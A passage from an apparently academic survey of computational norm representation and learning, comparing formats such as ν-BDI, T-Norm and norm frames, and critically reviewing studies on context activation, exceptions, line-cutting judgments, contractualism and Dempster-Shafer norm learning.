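Only one version of the plan complies with both norms. The agent needs the simulation to find it, because no norms are in force at the start for the agent to check the plan against. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, so the plan's first action activates the prohibition that its second action might violate.

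Meneguzzi and colleagues contrast the ν-BDI architecture with earlier ones that removed whole plans from an agent's plan library. If the phone's owner were an agent of the earlier kind, a ban on phone talk in the reading room might remove the plan "answer the call" altogether. A ν-BDI agent would rule out only the version of the plan in which it talks at the desk, and could still take the call outside.

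A norm in ν-BDI can target an action or a state, and the difference matters when several actions lead to the same state. In the paper's example, the law forbids taking heroin but not being under the influence of an opiate, so a patient on prescribed morphine does not violate it. If the law forbade the state instead, both the patient and the heroin user would violate it.

The agent may also break a norm if it could not otherwise reach its goal and the goal is worth more. Alechina and colleagues describe agents in N-2APL, another agent language, that also weigh the sanction, and accept it when obeying an obligation would prevent them from reaching an important goal. An owner expecting a call from a hospital might reason this way and talk at the desk. Talking there would still be forbidden, unless the library's norms have an exception for such calls.

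ν-BDI depends on two assumptions that make checking easier than it would be for an observer. Actions always succeed, and the agent recognises them by their names in its own plan. If the plan contains the step "evacuate(1, 2)", the agent only has to compare this label with the label in the norm. Somebody watching the owner whisper into a phone has no such label to compare.

### Common and rare fields

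There is no agreed list of what a norm record must contain. Roshankish and Fornara (2024), in *How to Formalize Different Types of Norms in Multi-agent Systems*, point out that papers proposing a format therefore don't always specify which norms it can express. They suggest four types, and a single norm can belong to several:

- **Norms with an activation condition.** The condition can be an event, a state of affairs, or an event that counts only in certain states.
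- **Norms with a specific or general addressee.** A driver who enters central Milan at restricted hours must pay a charge, and the system knows who owes it as soon as the car enters. But Italian libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its distribution begins, and this applies to every librarian. The system learns of a particular offender only when one of them lends it, and several may do so.
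- **Norms with a time limit.** The limit may depend on when the norm became active. The Milan charge is due by midnight on the day of entry, for example.
- **Norms that give someone a power.** If PhD students must write a conference paper when their supervisor asks, the supervisor has the power to create an obligation.

Because of these distinctions, some formats cannot represent some norms. A format that requires a named addressee at activation cannot represent the DVD rule, and one that allows only fixed dates cannot represent the Milan charge. The Open Digital Rights Language, a web standard for policies on digital content, has no formal semantics, so a program cannot automatically check compliance with policies written in it.

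Time limits are also ambiguous, because an obligation may end at its deadline or continue after it. A student who hands in an assignment late can no longer fulfil the obligation, but a driver who misses the midnight deadline still owes the charge, plus a fine. ν-BDI uses a single field for both the deadline and the end of the obligation, so it represents the student's case better than the driver's.

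Roshankish and Fornara write most of their examples in their own format, T-Norm, whose rules have the parts ON, THEN and ELSE. In the Milan example, entry triggers the first rule, which creates an obligation to pay. The second rule marks this obligation as fulfilled if payment is made before midnight and as violated otherwise.

Olson's "norm frames" let a program learn a norm piece by piece, since people rarely express one all at once. A speaker may first mention that Mary was wearing shoes, then that she was in a home in Korea, and only later that she shouldn't have been wearing them. Each frame has separate slots for context, behaviour and evaluation, which the program can fill at different times. The frame also belongs to a set of beliefs attributed to a particular person or group, so it records whose norm it is.

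| Field | Four-part record | ν-BDI | T-Norm | Norm frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Obligation, prohibition | Obligation, prohibition | Obligation, prohibition, with permissions as exceptions | Six categories, including "optional" |
| Addressee | No field | Yes | Yes | Inside the behaviour slot |
| Activation condition | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an event | Yes, as context |
| Target | State | Action or state | Action | Action or state |
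| Deadline or expiry | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sanction | Yes | No | No separate part | No |
| Whose norm it is | No | No | No | Yes |

All four formats have a category, a condition and a target, and three have a time limit. Fields for the sanction and the community are rare, although Malle, Austerweil and colleagues concluded that a stored norm must include the community. None has a field for norm strength. The size of a sanction is not a reliable substitute, because a library could charge a small fine for something its readers strongly condemn.

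Olson's survey compares three older formats, deontic logics, logic programs and normative multi-agent systems, by whether they can represent norms about complex objects and relations and whether a program can build up their norms piece by piece. Deontic logics fail on the first criterion, the other two partly succeed, and all three fail on the second. Norm frames do well on both, but Olson designed them to meet these criteria. A survey that compared how well the formats handle deadlines and sanctions would favour the multi-agent systems.

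Adding information to a norm piece by piece can also reverse its meaning, as one of Olson's examples unintentionally shows. Karli tells an assistant not to cook peppers with a plastic spatula, and later adds that it's fine while her son is asleep. The program stores "her son is asleep" in the context slot and leaves the evaluation as "impermissible". But Olson defines the context as the condition under which a norm is active, so the completed frame forbids the cooking only while the son is asleep, the opposite of what Karli meant. The second remark was an exception and needed its own slot or record.

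People usually fill in the records by hand, which Olson describes as still the state of the art in 2025. Olson wrote about fifty rules that turn sentences such as "You should not eat in the library" into norm frames. The program was tested on 105 short English sentences, 50 of which expressed a norm. It found 48 of those and built a correct frame for each, and it wrongly picked out 2 of the other 55. But Olson calls the sentences a training set, and they are simple, so the result is weak evidence of how the rules would handle a library's actual regulations.

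### When no norm mentions the action

Even when its records have every field, the program needs a default for actions that no record covers, such as the crossword in the reading room. Olson implements two defaults. Under permissive closure, an action is permissible unless a norm forbids it, which is weak permission in deontic logic. Under prohibitive closure, an action is forbidden unless a norm permits it.

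Olson's planner applies the default when it checks an action. Each plan has a precondition about what the relevant person believes is permissible, and the program checks it by searching that person's stored norms. Suppose Karli has told a care robot, "You must share my medical records with my children." The planner treats this obligation only as a permission, so the obligation does not make the robot start sharing anything. But if someone proposes telling her children that she has dementia, the program can infer that this counts as sharing her medical records, and it allows the plan. If someone proposes telling a neighbour, no norm covers the action, so the planner blocks it under prohibitive closure and allows it under permissive closure.

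Olson recommends choosing by the type of action, with prohibitive closure for sensitive actions such as sharing personal information and permissive closure for simple ones such as sitting on a couch. This is presumably because a gap in the robot's knowledge can expose Karli's diagnosis under permissive closure, but only makes the robot less useful under prohibitive closure. ν-BDI doesn't offer this choice. It leaves out permissions for simplicity, and a plan violates no norm if no obligation or prohibition applies to it.

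Prohibitive closure causes a different problem in a program that judges other people's conduct. The program would declare the crossword, turning a page and tying a shoelace forbidden unless someone had written permissions for them. These would be false reports about the library's norms, whereas a robot that declines to act makes no claim about norms. Permissive closure gives better answers in the library, although "no norm found" would be more accurate where the records are known to be incomplete.

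The default also determines which records are worth storing. Under permissive closure, the permission to whisper briefly matters only because it can override the ban on phone talk. A permission to read would have no effect unless some ban also covered reading. Under prohibitive closure, a ban has no effect unless it overrides a broader permission. A set of norms written for one default can therefore give wrong verdicts under the other, even if every record is correct.

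## Context: which norms apply here, and their exceptions

Permissive and prohibitive closure apply only after a program has searched its norms and found none that covers the action. Malle and colleagues warn that comparing every action an agent considers with every norm it knows could quickly become unmanageable. It would also produce wrong verdicts, because running is fine on a jogging path but not in a library. Norm activation limits the search to norms for the current context. The importance of this step depends on how much norms differ between contexts.

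### How much norms vary between scenes

Sarathy and colleagues ran two experiments on this with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first, 100 people each looked at four of eight photographs of everyday scenes and had 60 seconds per picture to type actions. Some listed what one is "allowed" to do there, others what one is "not allowed" to do, and others what one is "supposed" to do.

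In the detailed results, which cover permissions, 84% of participants listed reading for the library and 68% listed studying. For the jogging path, 87% listed walking and 87% running. Of the 56 permitted actions in the top-seven lists for the eight scenes, only 5 appeared in more than one scene. Malle and colleagues similarly report that 95% of obligations applied to only one of the scenes they used.

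In the second experiment, 360 people saw the same pictures, again four each, with 14 actions per picture. Seven were "local", meaning that they were the most common answers for that scene in the first experiment. The other seven were "imported" from the top answers for other scenes. The library's imported actions included eating from the beach, talking from the restaurant and running from the jogging path. The participants who judged permissions accepted these shares:

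| Scene | Local actions | Imported actions |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 99% | 43% |
| Jogging path | 99% | 75% |
| All eight scenes | 97.2% | 66.1% |

When people judged actions that others had named as permitted in a different scene, they rejected about a third, so context matters. But they accepted the other two thirds, so permissions carry over between scenes far more often than the first experiment suggests. The actions that come to mind vary more between scenes than the permissions do. People asked about a library think of what a library is for. Only 32% mentioned using computers, yet participants accepted nearly all the actions named for the library when asked about them directly. A program that took its permissions only from the actions people list would miss many of them.

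Another 32% of the first group listed "being quiet" as something one is allowed to do in a library. Being quiet is presumably obligatory there, so these participants seem to have used "allowed" in the wide sense that includes obligatory actions.

The pictures also limit the experiments. A photograph shows the place and roughly the activity, but the verdict on the whisper depends on whether the phone rang a minute earlier and how long its owner talks. The participants came from a single online labour market, so their agreement doesn't show that other communities share these norms. They reported what they believed the norms were, and nobody compared their answers with what people in a real library do or demand of each other. A library and a jogging path also differ in almost every way, so the results can't show which feature of the library makes running unacceptable there.

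### Two ways to activate norms

Malle and colleagues describe two ways that features of a context could activate norms. In a **context-first** mechanism, the agent collects features until one context is likely enough, then loads all the norms for that context. In a **feature-first** mechanism, single features, such as a chair or someone else's phone, each trigger their own norms without the agent having to decide what context it is in.

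In the library, the two mechanisms might work like this:

| What the agent notices | Context-first | Feature-first |
|---|---|---|
| Shelves, desks and people reading | Identifies a library and loads "be quiet", "no phone talk" and "brief whispers are fine" | The readers trigger "be quiet" and "brief whispers are fine" |
| A sign with a crossed-out phone | Becomes more confident that this is a library | The sign triggers "no phone talk" |
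| A phone rings | Needs a further context, "receiving a call", to load "answer it" | The ring triggers "answer it" |
| The owner reaches the pavement | Drops the library's norms | Readers and sign are gone, so their norms lapse |

Both mechanisms reach the same norms here, but the context-first one handles the ring less easily. It must either keep two contexts active at once or store "a call in a library" as a separate context. With 20 places and 20 kinds of event, the second option would mean storing 400 contexts. A feature-first agent handles such combinations without storing each one.

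The verdicts differ when the library's staff hold a party in the reading room after closing time and a guest takes a phone call. A context-first agent that recognises the party loads party norms and finds the call permissible. A feature-first agent still sees the sign, which triggers the ban on phone talk, while the music and wine glasses trigger more relaxed norms, so it faces a conflict that none of the guests would notice. The feature-first mechanism fails here because, as Malle and colleagues point out, it relies on features that occur together triggering the right set of norms.

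The context-first agent does worse in an unfamiliar setting. If it has no stored context for a night train with sleeping passengers, it has no norms to load, whereas a feature-based agent could apply "keep your voice down" wherever it detects a sleeping person. Combining the two mechanisms therefore seems more promising than using either alone. Features would trigger the first few norms, and the recognised context would then remove those that don't belong.

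There is little evidence on which mechanism people use. Malle and colleagues cite experiments in which litter on the floor activated the norm against littering and the sight of a library activated the norm of being quiet. These experiments don't settle the question, because the litter seems to be a feature and the library a context. A better test would keep the library the same and change only the people in it, from readers to party guests.

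Malle and colleagues also think it implausible that recognising a context requires every condition on a list to be true. They suggest estimating the overall likelihood instead, so that a reading room without visible shelves could still count as a library. In 2019 they thought artificial agents could not yet recognise the relations that define many contexts, such as a person in a certain role doing something in a certain space, but that was before today's vision-language models.

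### Why the list of conditions never ends

Even if a system correctly recognises that it is in a library, applying "no phone talk" without exceptions would wrongly forbid a reader from calling an ambulance for someone who has collapsed. An exception for emergencies would allow that call, but it would not cover the librarian who answers the phone at the front desk or an engineer who may need to test the line. The exceptions also have exceptions, since the reader who called the ambulance has no further reason to stay on the phone once the crew has arrived.

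*When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine et al., 2024) gives the example of a park that bans vehicles. Read literally, the rule keeps out ambulances and wheelchairs. It may let in drones, which aren't quite vehicles but could be just as disruptive. Adding exceptions helps with the wheelchair but not with the drone, because keeping drones out means applying the rule beyond its literal wording.

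A long list of conditions would be a problem even if someone could finish it. In ordinary logic, a program can apply the rule "if this is a library, and there is no emergency, and the speaker isn't a librarian, then phone talk is forbidden" only after it has established every condition, including that there is no emergency. People assume that the ban holds and change their minds if they see signs of an emergency, such as a person lying on the floor.

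### Letting a specific rule defeat a general one

Defeasible deontic logic reproduces this pattern. Its ordinary rules are defeasible, which means that they give a verdict unless something defeats it. The author of the rules also states which rule has priority when two of them conflict. A common basis for this is specificity: a rule that has all the conditions of another, and more, takes priority over it. (The logic also has strict rules, which nothing can defeat, but the library example doesn't need them.)

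Leaving strict rules aside, a program may draw a conclusion if it passes two tests:

1. At least one rule for the conclusion applies, meaning that the program can establish all the rule's conditions.
2. Every rule for an incompatible conclusion either doesn't apply or loses to an applicable rule on the conclusion's own side.

Suppose that the owner's whisper counts as phone talk, and that the library has three rules. The arrow ⇒ means "normally leads to":

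- **r1:** library ⇒ F(phone talk)
- **r2:** library, brief whisper ⇒ P(phone talk)
- **r3:** library, brief whisper, exam in progress ⇒ F(phone talk)

By specificity, r2 has priority over r1, and r3 over r2. The program knows that the owner is in the library and that the whisper is brief. It derives the permission as follows:

1. Both conditions of r2 hold, so there is an applicable rule for P(phone talk).
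2. r1 also applies and supports the incompatible verdict F(phone talk), but it loses to r2.
3. r3 supports F(phone talk) too, but the program can't establish that an exam is in progress, so r3 doesn't apply.
4. No opposing rule is left, so the program concludes P(phone talk).

It can't derive the prohibition as well, because r2 stands against it and no applicable rule beats r2.

If the program is told that an exam is in progress, r3 applies and defeats r2. The program withdraws the permission and concludes F(phone talk). In standard deontic logic, a new fact can only add conclusions, and a conflict between two obligations makes everything obligatory. Here, if r1 and r2 had no order of priority, neither verdict would follow and the rest of the system would be unaffected. But under permissive closure the program would then report the whisper as permissible, even though the rules didn't settle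 whether it was.

With this approach, a program can apply a norm without first ruling out every exception. But it treats an exam as absent unless its facts include one, and someone still has to write down each exception. Specificity also can't rank a duty to answer a call from a hospital against the ban on phone talk in a library, because neither condition, "a hospital is calling" or "this is a library", includes the other. The author of the rules has to rank the two norms by hand, or the program has to compare how strong they are.

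### How people judge exceptions that nobody listed

Awad and colleagues studied how people handle such cases without a written list. They chose the rule against cutting in line, which everyone can state but has a wide range of exceptions. In 2020 they recruited 407 people on Mechanical Turk, of whom 301 remained after an attention check. Each participant imagined standing in one of three lines: at a deli (12 scenarios), for a single bathroom (7) or at airport security (6). In each scenario someone had a reason for not waiting, and the participant answered yes or no when asked if it was OK for that person to cut.

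The participants also estimated how much better or worse off cutting would leave the cutter, the line as a whole, and the first, middle and last person in it. They rated how likely the situation was, and how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in line. Half of them made these ratings before the judgments, and half afterwards.

Judgments varied by degree. The paper's appendix gives an average for each scenario but doesn't make clear whether it counts yes or no answers. The averages match the order of the scenarios in the chart of the preprint, *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), only if they count the people who answered no. On that reading, the results for six of the deli scenarios are:

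| Who wants to skip the line at the deli | Wants to buy something | Answered "yes, OK" |
|---|---|---|
| A diabetic who urgently needs sugar | Yes | 89% |
| A customer who dropped a soup spoon | No | 85% |
| A customer who wants more tap water | No | 56% |
| A customer with questions about a catering order for next week | No | 31% |
| A customer who has fasted for 24 hours and is extremely hungry | Yes | 31% |
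| A customer who wants a sandwich | Yes | 21% |

These percentages are approximate, because the fractions in the appendix imply about 400 respondents rather than 301. They still rule out a simple amendment that Awad and colleagues consider, that people may cut the line if they don't want its main service, because most participants let the diabetic cut to buy food but refused the customer who only had questions.

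To model the judgments, Awad and colleagues extended an existing formalism called a conditional preference network, or CP-net. A CP-net stores statements such as "I prefer red wine to white if the meal includes meat." Their extension, the SEP-net, has three layers:

- **Scenario variables** describe the situation, here the location and the reason for cutting.
- **Evaluation variables** are estimates of the consequences, such as how the first person in line would fare.
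- **Preference variables** hold the verdict, here whether cutting is acceptable.

A direct link from scenario to verdict represents following a rule without thinking about the details, while a link that passes through the evaluations represents deliberating about whether the rule should hold this time. Awad and colleagues found evidence of both. Answers differed between the airport and the other two locations, a difference they represent with a direct link, and most of the ratings were related to the verdict. The rating about everyone cutting in line correlated most strongly with the verdict.

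They then tested how well the network predicts a participant's verdict from the location, the reason and that participant's own ratings. The simpler of their two versions divides each set of ratings into four ranges, finds the majority verdict for each range, and roughly takes a vote across the different ratings. It was right 78.7% of the time, exactly as often as XGBoost, a standard machine learning method. The small differences on other measures are well within the variation between test runs, although the paper describes its model as outperforming the competitors. The advantages of the SEP-net are that a person can read it and that it trains faster.

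A cruder but more informative comparison is with always guessing the majority answer for each scenario. According to the appendix, this would be right about 72% of the time, so knowing a participant's ratings adds roughly seven percentage points. Most of what can be predicted depends on the scenario itself.

The ratings also don't show that people reached their verdicts by estimating consequences. Someone who had already decided that the sandwich buyer should wait might rate the harm to the line as larger for that reason. The order of the questions made no detectable difference. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because people evaluate the situation anyway when they judge it, but the result would be the same if the ratings merely followed the verdicts.

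The table suggests that participants considered the benefit to the cutter, although Awad and colleagues conclude that they generally considered only the cost to others. The diabetic and the customer who has fasted both want food ahead of the line and differ mainly in how badly they need it, yet their acceptance rates are almost 60 points apart. The statistical test compared participants who rated the benefit differently within the same scenario, so it would miss a difference in need that everyone recognises.

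### Exceptions as agreements

A SEP-net needs a new set of evaluation variables for every rule, and the formalism includes no method for choosing them. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, offers a general account of where rules and their exceptions come from. Sydney Levine also co-wrote the line-cutting study. In their view, the ideal moral judgment is the one that the people affected would agree to if they could bargain over the case rationally. Since bargaining over everything would take too much time and effort, people use approximations that take less. "Resource-rational" means that they balance the accuracy of a judgment against the time and effort needed to reach it.

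In a common model of such bargains, developed by the mathematician John Nash, the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. Suppose two people share 10 tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all 10 to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person gains nothing, so the product is 0. An even split gives them $5 and $10, a product of 50, the highest of any division. The total is only $15, but both have a reason to accept.

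Rules, one of the approximations, store the result of a bargain so that people can reuse it in similar cases. This requires a compromise between accuracy and generality. A rule against stealing from a particular woman in a particular café on 7 May would never be wrong, but it would apply only to that case. A rule against doing anything would cover every situation, but it would be wrong whenever someone should act. Useful rules fall between these extremes, so they have exceptions by design.

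Another approximation is to imagine the negotiation, which Levine and colleagues call virtual bargaining. A hungry person may decide whether to take a granola bar from a colleague's desk by imagining whether the colleague would agree. In one experiment, participants judged whether someone could paint a neighbour's house blue to earn a large sum when the neighbour couldn't be reached. Their judgments fitted a model in which this was permissible if the neighbour's share of the money was large enough that the neighbour would have agreed. Models based on rules alone or on total welfare fitted less well.

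In the library, this would explain why the whisper is permissible without needing a stored exception. Two whispered words barely disturb the readers and save the owner from losing the call, and any reader might be in the same position next week. The readers would probably agree to that but not to ten minutes of whispering, so the limit to "briefly" comes from the same calculation as the permission.

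The line-cutting results are compatible with this account, but they don't test it well. Awad and colleagues treat the question about everyone cutting in line as a measure of reasoning about agreement, but they asked participants how much better or worse off people would be, which is a question about consequences. Someone who cared only about total welfare could give the same answers. The house-painting experiment is better evidence because it compared the two explanations directly.

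One reply to Levine and colleagues is that people must first know whether a rule governs the situation. If they think one does, they look for it or work out what it probably is, rather than estimating what everyone present would accept. They might expect a rule when failing to coordinate would have serious consequences, as in road traffic, where nobody wants drivers to bargain at a junction. They might also expect one in public among strangers, whose preferences are hard to know. Someone whose phone rings in a friend's living room may consider whether the friend would mind, but in an unfamiliar library they are more likely to look for a sign.

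These cues are still hypotheses, but the objection matters especially for norm judgments. If the library's notice reads "No phones, no whispering", and readers follow it and insist on it, the whisper is forbidden there even if every reader would have agreed to an exception. Virtual bargaining doesn't show what the norm is, though it might explain why a community should change it or why nobody complains about a violation.

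*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) recommends that AI systems approximate the agreements people would make, but notes that these approximations may not suit other moral standards, such as those of a religious doctrine, equally well. For example, silence might be a religious duty in a monastery's library. A system that judged a whisper there by what would benefit everyone in the room could permit something the monks forbid.

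## Community: estimating which norms a group holds

To apply the rule against whispering in the monastery library, a system has to identify which group holds it. Suppose the monks let students use the library in summer, and the students whisper freely. "Whispering is forbidden here" then describes the monks' norm but not the students', although both groups are in the same room.

The community that holds a norm may differ from the people who have to comply with it. For example, monks may demand silence from visitors who see no need for it. ν-BDI and T-Norm record a norm's addressee, but this doesn't identify the community that holds the norm.

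Systems that do identify the community do so in different ways. In an electronic institution, such as one that runs on AMELI, the community is the institution's members, because its norms apply to the agents inside it. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) uses roles. In its simulated world, a norm about cleaning a river applies to any agent that looks like a cleaner. But the role only determines who has to clean, and the model assumes that every agent shares the norm. Olson uses group membership. The program stores each person's statements separately and gathers the evidence for a group's norm from its members' statements, so one person's statements can count towards several groups. The norms of Sarathy and colleagues have a context but no community, so the community is in effect whoever supplied the data.

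An index only marks whose norm it is. The program still has to estimate what the group's norms are, and these three projects do so from different evidence: yes-or-no judgments, statements about norms, and behaviour.

### Counting endorsements

Sarathy and colleagues take their certainty intervals from Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining uncertain evidence that lets a program leave part of its belief uncommitted. A program can assign 0.3 to "talking is permitted", 0.2 to "not permitted" and the remaining 0.5 to "one or the other", whereas in ordinary probability a 0.3 chance that talking is permitted implies a 0.7 chance that it isn't. The lower end of the interval, α, is the belief that directly supports "permitted", here 0.3. The upper end, β, is all the belief that doesn't count against "permitted", here 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

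The evidence comes from sources, such as a reader, a librarian or a sign. Each source endorses a norm, rejects it, or takes no position, and the program can give some sources more weight than others. The algorithm considers k norms together, all for the same context and the same deontic category. Each hypothesis assigns yes or no to every norm, so there are 2^k hypotheses: 64 for six norms, 16,384 for fourteen, and over a billion for thirty. The advantage of considering the norms together is that the algorithm can represent dependencies between them, such as the likelihood that a library that forbids talking also forbids yelling.

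For a norm N and a new source's answers d, the update is a weighted average of the old estimate and the new evidence:

- α(new) = p₁ · α(old) + p₂ · Bel(N | d)
- β(new) = p₁ · β(old) + p₂ · Pl(N | d)

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. Bel and Pl stand for belief and plausibility, the lower and upper values. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, give the formulas for the conditional terms:

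- Bel(N | d) = Bel(N and d) / [Bel(N and d) + Pl(d without N)]
- Pl(N | d) = Pl(N and d) / [Pl(N and d) + Bel(d without N)]

Suppose that the interval for "talking is permitted in the library" is currently 0.4 to 0.8, that p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, and that a reader says talking is permitted. (These numbers are invented.)

1. The reader's answers include N, so "d without N" is impossible, and both its belief and its plausibility are 0.
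2. Both fractions therefore equal 1.
3. α becomes 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46.
4. β becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82.

The same formulas give the results for other answers:

| The reader's answer | Bel(N given d) | Pl(N given d) | New interval | Width (before: 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 0.46 to 0.82 | 0.36 |
| No | 0 | 0 | 0.36 to 0.72 | 0.36 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.36 to 0.82 | 0.46 |

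The last row is awkward because a reader who expresses no view makes the program less certain, unless the program sets p₂ to 0 for that reader.

The order of the answers also matters if the weights stay constant. Starting from complete ignorance with the same weights, ten yeses followed by ten noes give an interval of 0.23 to 0.35, while ten noes followed by ten yeses give 0.65 to 0.77. Later answers count for more, which could be useful if a community's norms are changing, but a program that happens to get the strict readers' answers last would misjudge the library's norms.

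### What the width of the interval measures

A yes and a no narrow the interval by the same amount, so its width depends on the amount of evidence, not on whether the sources agree. The results in the second paper confirm this. In its simulation, two agents walk from a library into a boardroom while learning permissions from people's judgments. Agent 1 always knows which room it is in, while Agent 2 is unsure near the door.

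| Permission | Share of people who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the library | 100% | 0.63 to 1.00 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
| Talking in the library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| Drinking in the library | No data | 0 to 1 | 0.29 to 0.89 |

Without data, Agent 1's interval covers the whole range. After learning, it is about 0.37 wide both for reading, on which everyone agreed, and for talking, on which people were split. Sarathy and colleagues say the remaining uncertainty reflects imperfect agreement, but these equal widths don't support that.

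Disagreement affects the interval's position instead. Neither paper gives the values of p₁ and p₂, but if 30 answers each get a weight of 1/30, the formulas reproduce, to within about 0.02, all ten intervals for which Agent 1 had data. With these weights, the algorithm amounts to a running average of the answers plus a remainder of initial ignorance, which pulls the midpoint towards 0.5. This is why the midpoint for reading is only 0.82 although nobody disagreed. A program that uses the midpoint as the level of agreement will therefore underestimate strong consensus until it has many more answers.

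Agent 2's results show that a narrow interval can also be wrong. Near the door, it counted the same observations towards both rooms, so it had more data and mostly ended with narrower intervals. But everyone had said that talking was permitted in the boardroom, and Agent 2 counted some of this evidence towards the library. Its interval for talking in the library is 0.57 to 0.78, which excludes the true share of 0.42. Similarly, a program that mistakes a few students for monks could become more certain about the monks' norms but less accurate.

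In the original test, Sarathy and colleagues gave the algorithm 30 people's judgments on six actions in a library and six on a jogging path, taken from the picture experiment described earlier. Four actions appeared in both sets: running, sitting, walking and washing hands. For each scene, the intervals moved towards the share of people who had said yes, so the algorithm learned that running is acceptable on the path but not in the library. This is a fairly easy test, since keeping a separate average of people's answers for each scene would have achieved the same.

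The algorithm learned norms from people's answers to questions like "Are you allowed to do this here?", so the participants had already done the harder part, which was working out what the norms were. In a real library, the program would have to infer endorsements from what it observes. The papers propose treating a student who reads as endorsing permission to read, and a person who is quiet as endorsing an obligation to be quiet. The first inference is reasonable, although the same rule would treat a man eating a sandwich under a "no food" sign as endorsing permission to eat. Quietness is much weaker evidence, because the person may have nobody to talk to.

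### Combining what people say

Olson's "deontic belief functions" also use Dempster-Shafer theory, but their evidence is what people say about norms. In the running example, a visitor wants to learn how an invented people called the Flarps view wearing shoes in public. Karli, a Flarp, remarks in the library that you don't have to wear shoes. Demarcus, a coffee shop worker whose boss is scolding him, yells at the visitor to put shoes on.

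The program considers three answers: the Flarps believe that shoes are obligatory, optional or impermissible. Karli's remark rules out "obligatory" but doesn't choose between the other two, so the program assigns her support to the pair. It considers her 90% reliable and leaves the remaining 0.1 uncommitted. Demarcus is under pressure, so his demand gets only 0.3, with 0.7 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies every part of one person's evidence by every part of the other's:

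| | Demarcus: obligatory (0.3) | Demarcus: uncommitted (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Karli: optional or impermissible (0.9)** | Contradiction: 0.27 | Optional or impermissible: 0.63 |
| **Karli: uncommitted (0.1)** | Obligatory: 0.03 | Uncommitted: 0.07 |

The program discards the contradictory 0.27 and divides the other values by the remaining 0.73. "Optional or impermissible" gets 0.86, "obligatory" gets 0.04, and 0.10 stays uncommitted. The interval for "not obligatory" is therefore 0.86 to 0.96. Its midpoint of 0.91 is above the 0.9 threshold Olson chose, so the program concludes that the Flarps don't consider shoes obligatory.

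Olson derives the method from a list of requirements. Agreement should strengthen a conclusion, the order of the statements should make no difference, and repeating a statement should add nothing. No speaker should completely override another, so the program always assigns some doubt, even to a fully trusted speaker. It should also never attribute contradictory norms to the same group. Independence from order is a clear advantage over the running average, which can give the latest speakers the most weight.

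A hearer estimates a speaker's reliability by asking, "How often would I say what I really believe in that situation?" Olson admits that this is a problem for an artificial agent, which has no experience of being scolded by a boss. Olson also deliberately leaves out inheritance here, so the program requires direct evidence for every combination of behaviour and context. A population might believe that harming people is impermissible and still accept war, which involves harm, and a program meant to describe what people believe shouldn't correct that inconsistency.

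Discarding contradictions causes a more serious problem when members of a group disagree. Suppose six of ten readers say whispering is optional, four say it is forbidden, and the program considers each 90% reliable. Dempster's rule then gives 0.99 to "optional", while the running average would leave the interval near the middle. Dempster's rule suits sensors that measure a single fact, since two sensors that contradict each other can't both be right. But two readers who disagree can both be reporting their own views correctly. Olson's argument depends on the premise that any member's belief is also the group's belief, which fails when members disagree. Even if the majority view counted as the group's norm, a certainty of 0.99 would hide the fact that four of the ten readers disagree.

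### Whether moral axioms protect a learner

A program that believes what people tell it can also learn from people who lie, joke or have terrible values. Olson gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and misogynistic views on Twitter within a day. As a remedy, Olson tests seven moral axioms that take priority over anything the program learns from others. Six prohibit harming someone, lying, breaking an agreement, acting unfairly, encroaching on someone's freedom and denying someone necessary resources. The seventh is an obligation to help.

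The test adapts a task that psychologists use to see whether people distinguish moral rules from conventions. Olson turned descriptions of transgressions from earlier studies into 109 norms, 34 moral and 75 conventional. The program received the usual norms in the "Normal World" and their opposites in the "Inverted World", such as that people should hit each other and talk back to their teachers.

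| | Without axioms | With axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Normal World, all norms | 109 of 109 | 109 of 109 |
| Inverted World, moral norms | 0 of 34 | 28 of 34 |
| Inverted World, conventions | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

In the Inverted World, an answer counts as "correct" if the program rejected what it was told about a moral norm or accepted the local practice for a convention. The program made one mistake with conventions, because its background knowledge linked talking back to a teacher with harm.

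The protection worked almost entirely for prohibitions. The program was right about all 27 norms that rested on a moral prohibition, but only 1 of the 7 that rested on the obligation to help. The difference comes from inheritance, which extends the ban on harm to hitting. But a general obligation to help doesn't imply an obligation to help this injured person now, since someone could fulfil it by helping somebody else. So when the program was given the statement that one shouldn't help the injured, it found no contradiction with its axioms.

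These figures are weak evidence of how well the program would handle real speakers. Within each world, every speaker taught the same lesson, so the program never had to combine conflicting statements. Olson set every speaker's reliability to 0.9, so a single statement gives an interval of 0.9 to 1, which is enough to pass the threshold. The result of 28 out of 34 also depends on Olson adding 120 facts and 20 rules to the program's knowledge and, where earlier studies disagreed on whether a norm was moral or conventional, choosing the label that fitted the axioms.

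The test also concerns which norms a program should adopt as its own, whereas a norm judgment is about which norms a community has. As norm judgments, the program without axioms' answers were right for all 34 moral norms of the Inverted World, since hitting people is obligatory there. Olson's design stores what a population believes separately from the attitude the program adopts, so a robot in the Inverted World could report that the locals demand hitting while refusing to hit anyone. The axioms are probably best used to shape only the program's own attitude, because a program that let them change its reports could not recognise a community with bad norms.

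### Inferring rules from behaviour

People often follow norms that nobody mentions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan study agents that learn such norms by watching others. They use a Markov game, a simulation in which several agents act at each step, jointly change a shared world, and collect their own rewards. The agents get rewards for eating apples, which regrow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Cleaning the river takes effort that an agent could put into eating.

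A norm in this world is a rule that classifies an agent's history as compliant or not. A prohibition lists actions and the effect they must not have, such as moving onto a square with apples in another agent's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a time limit. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

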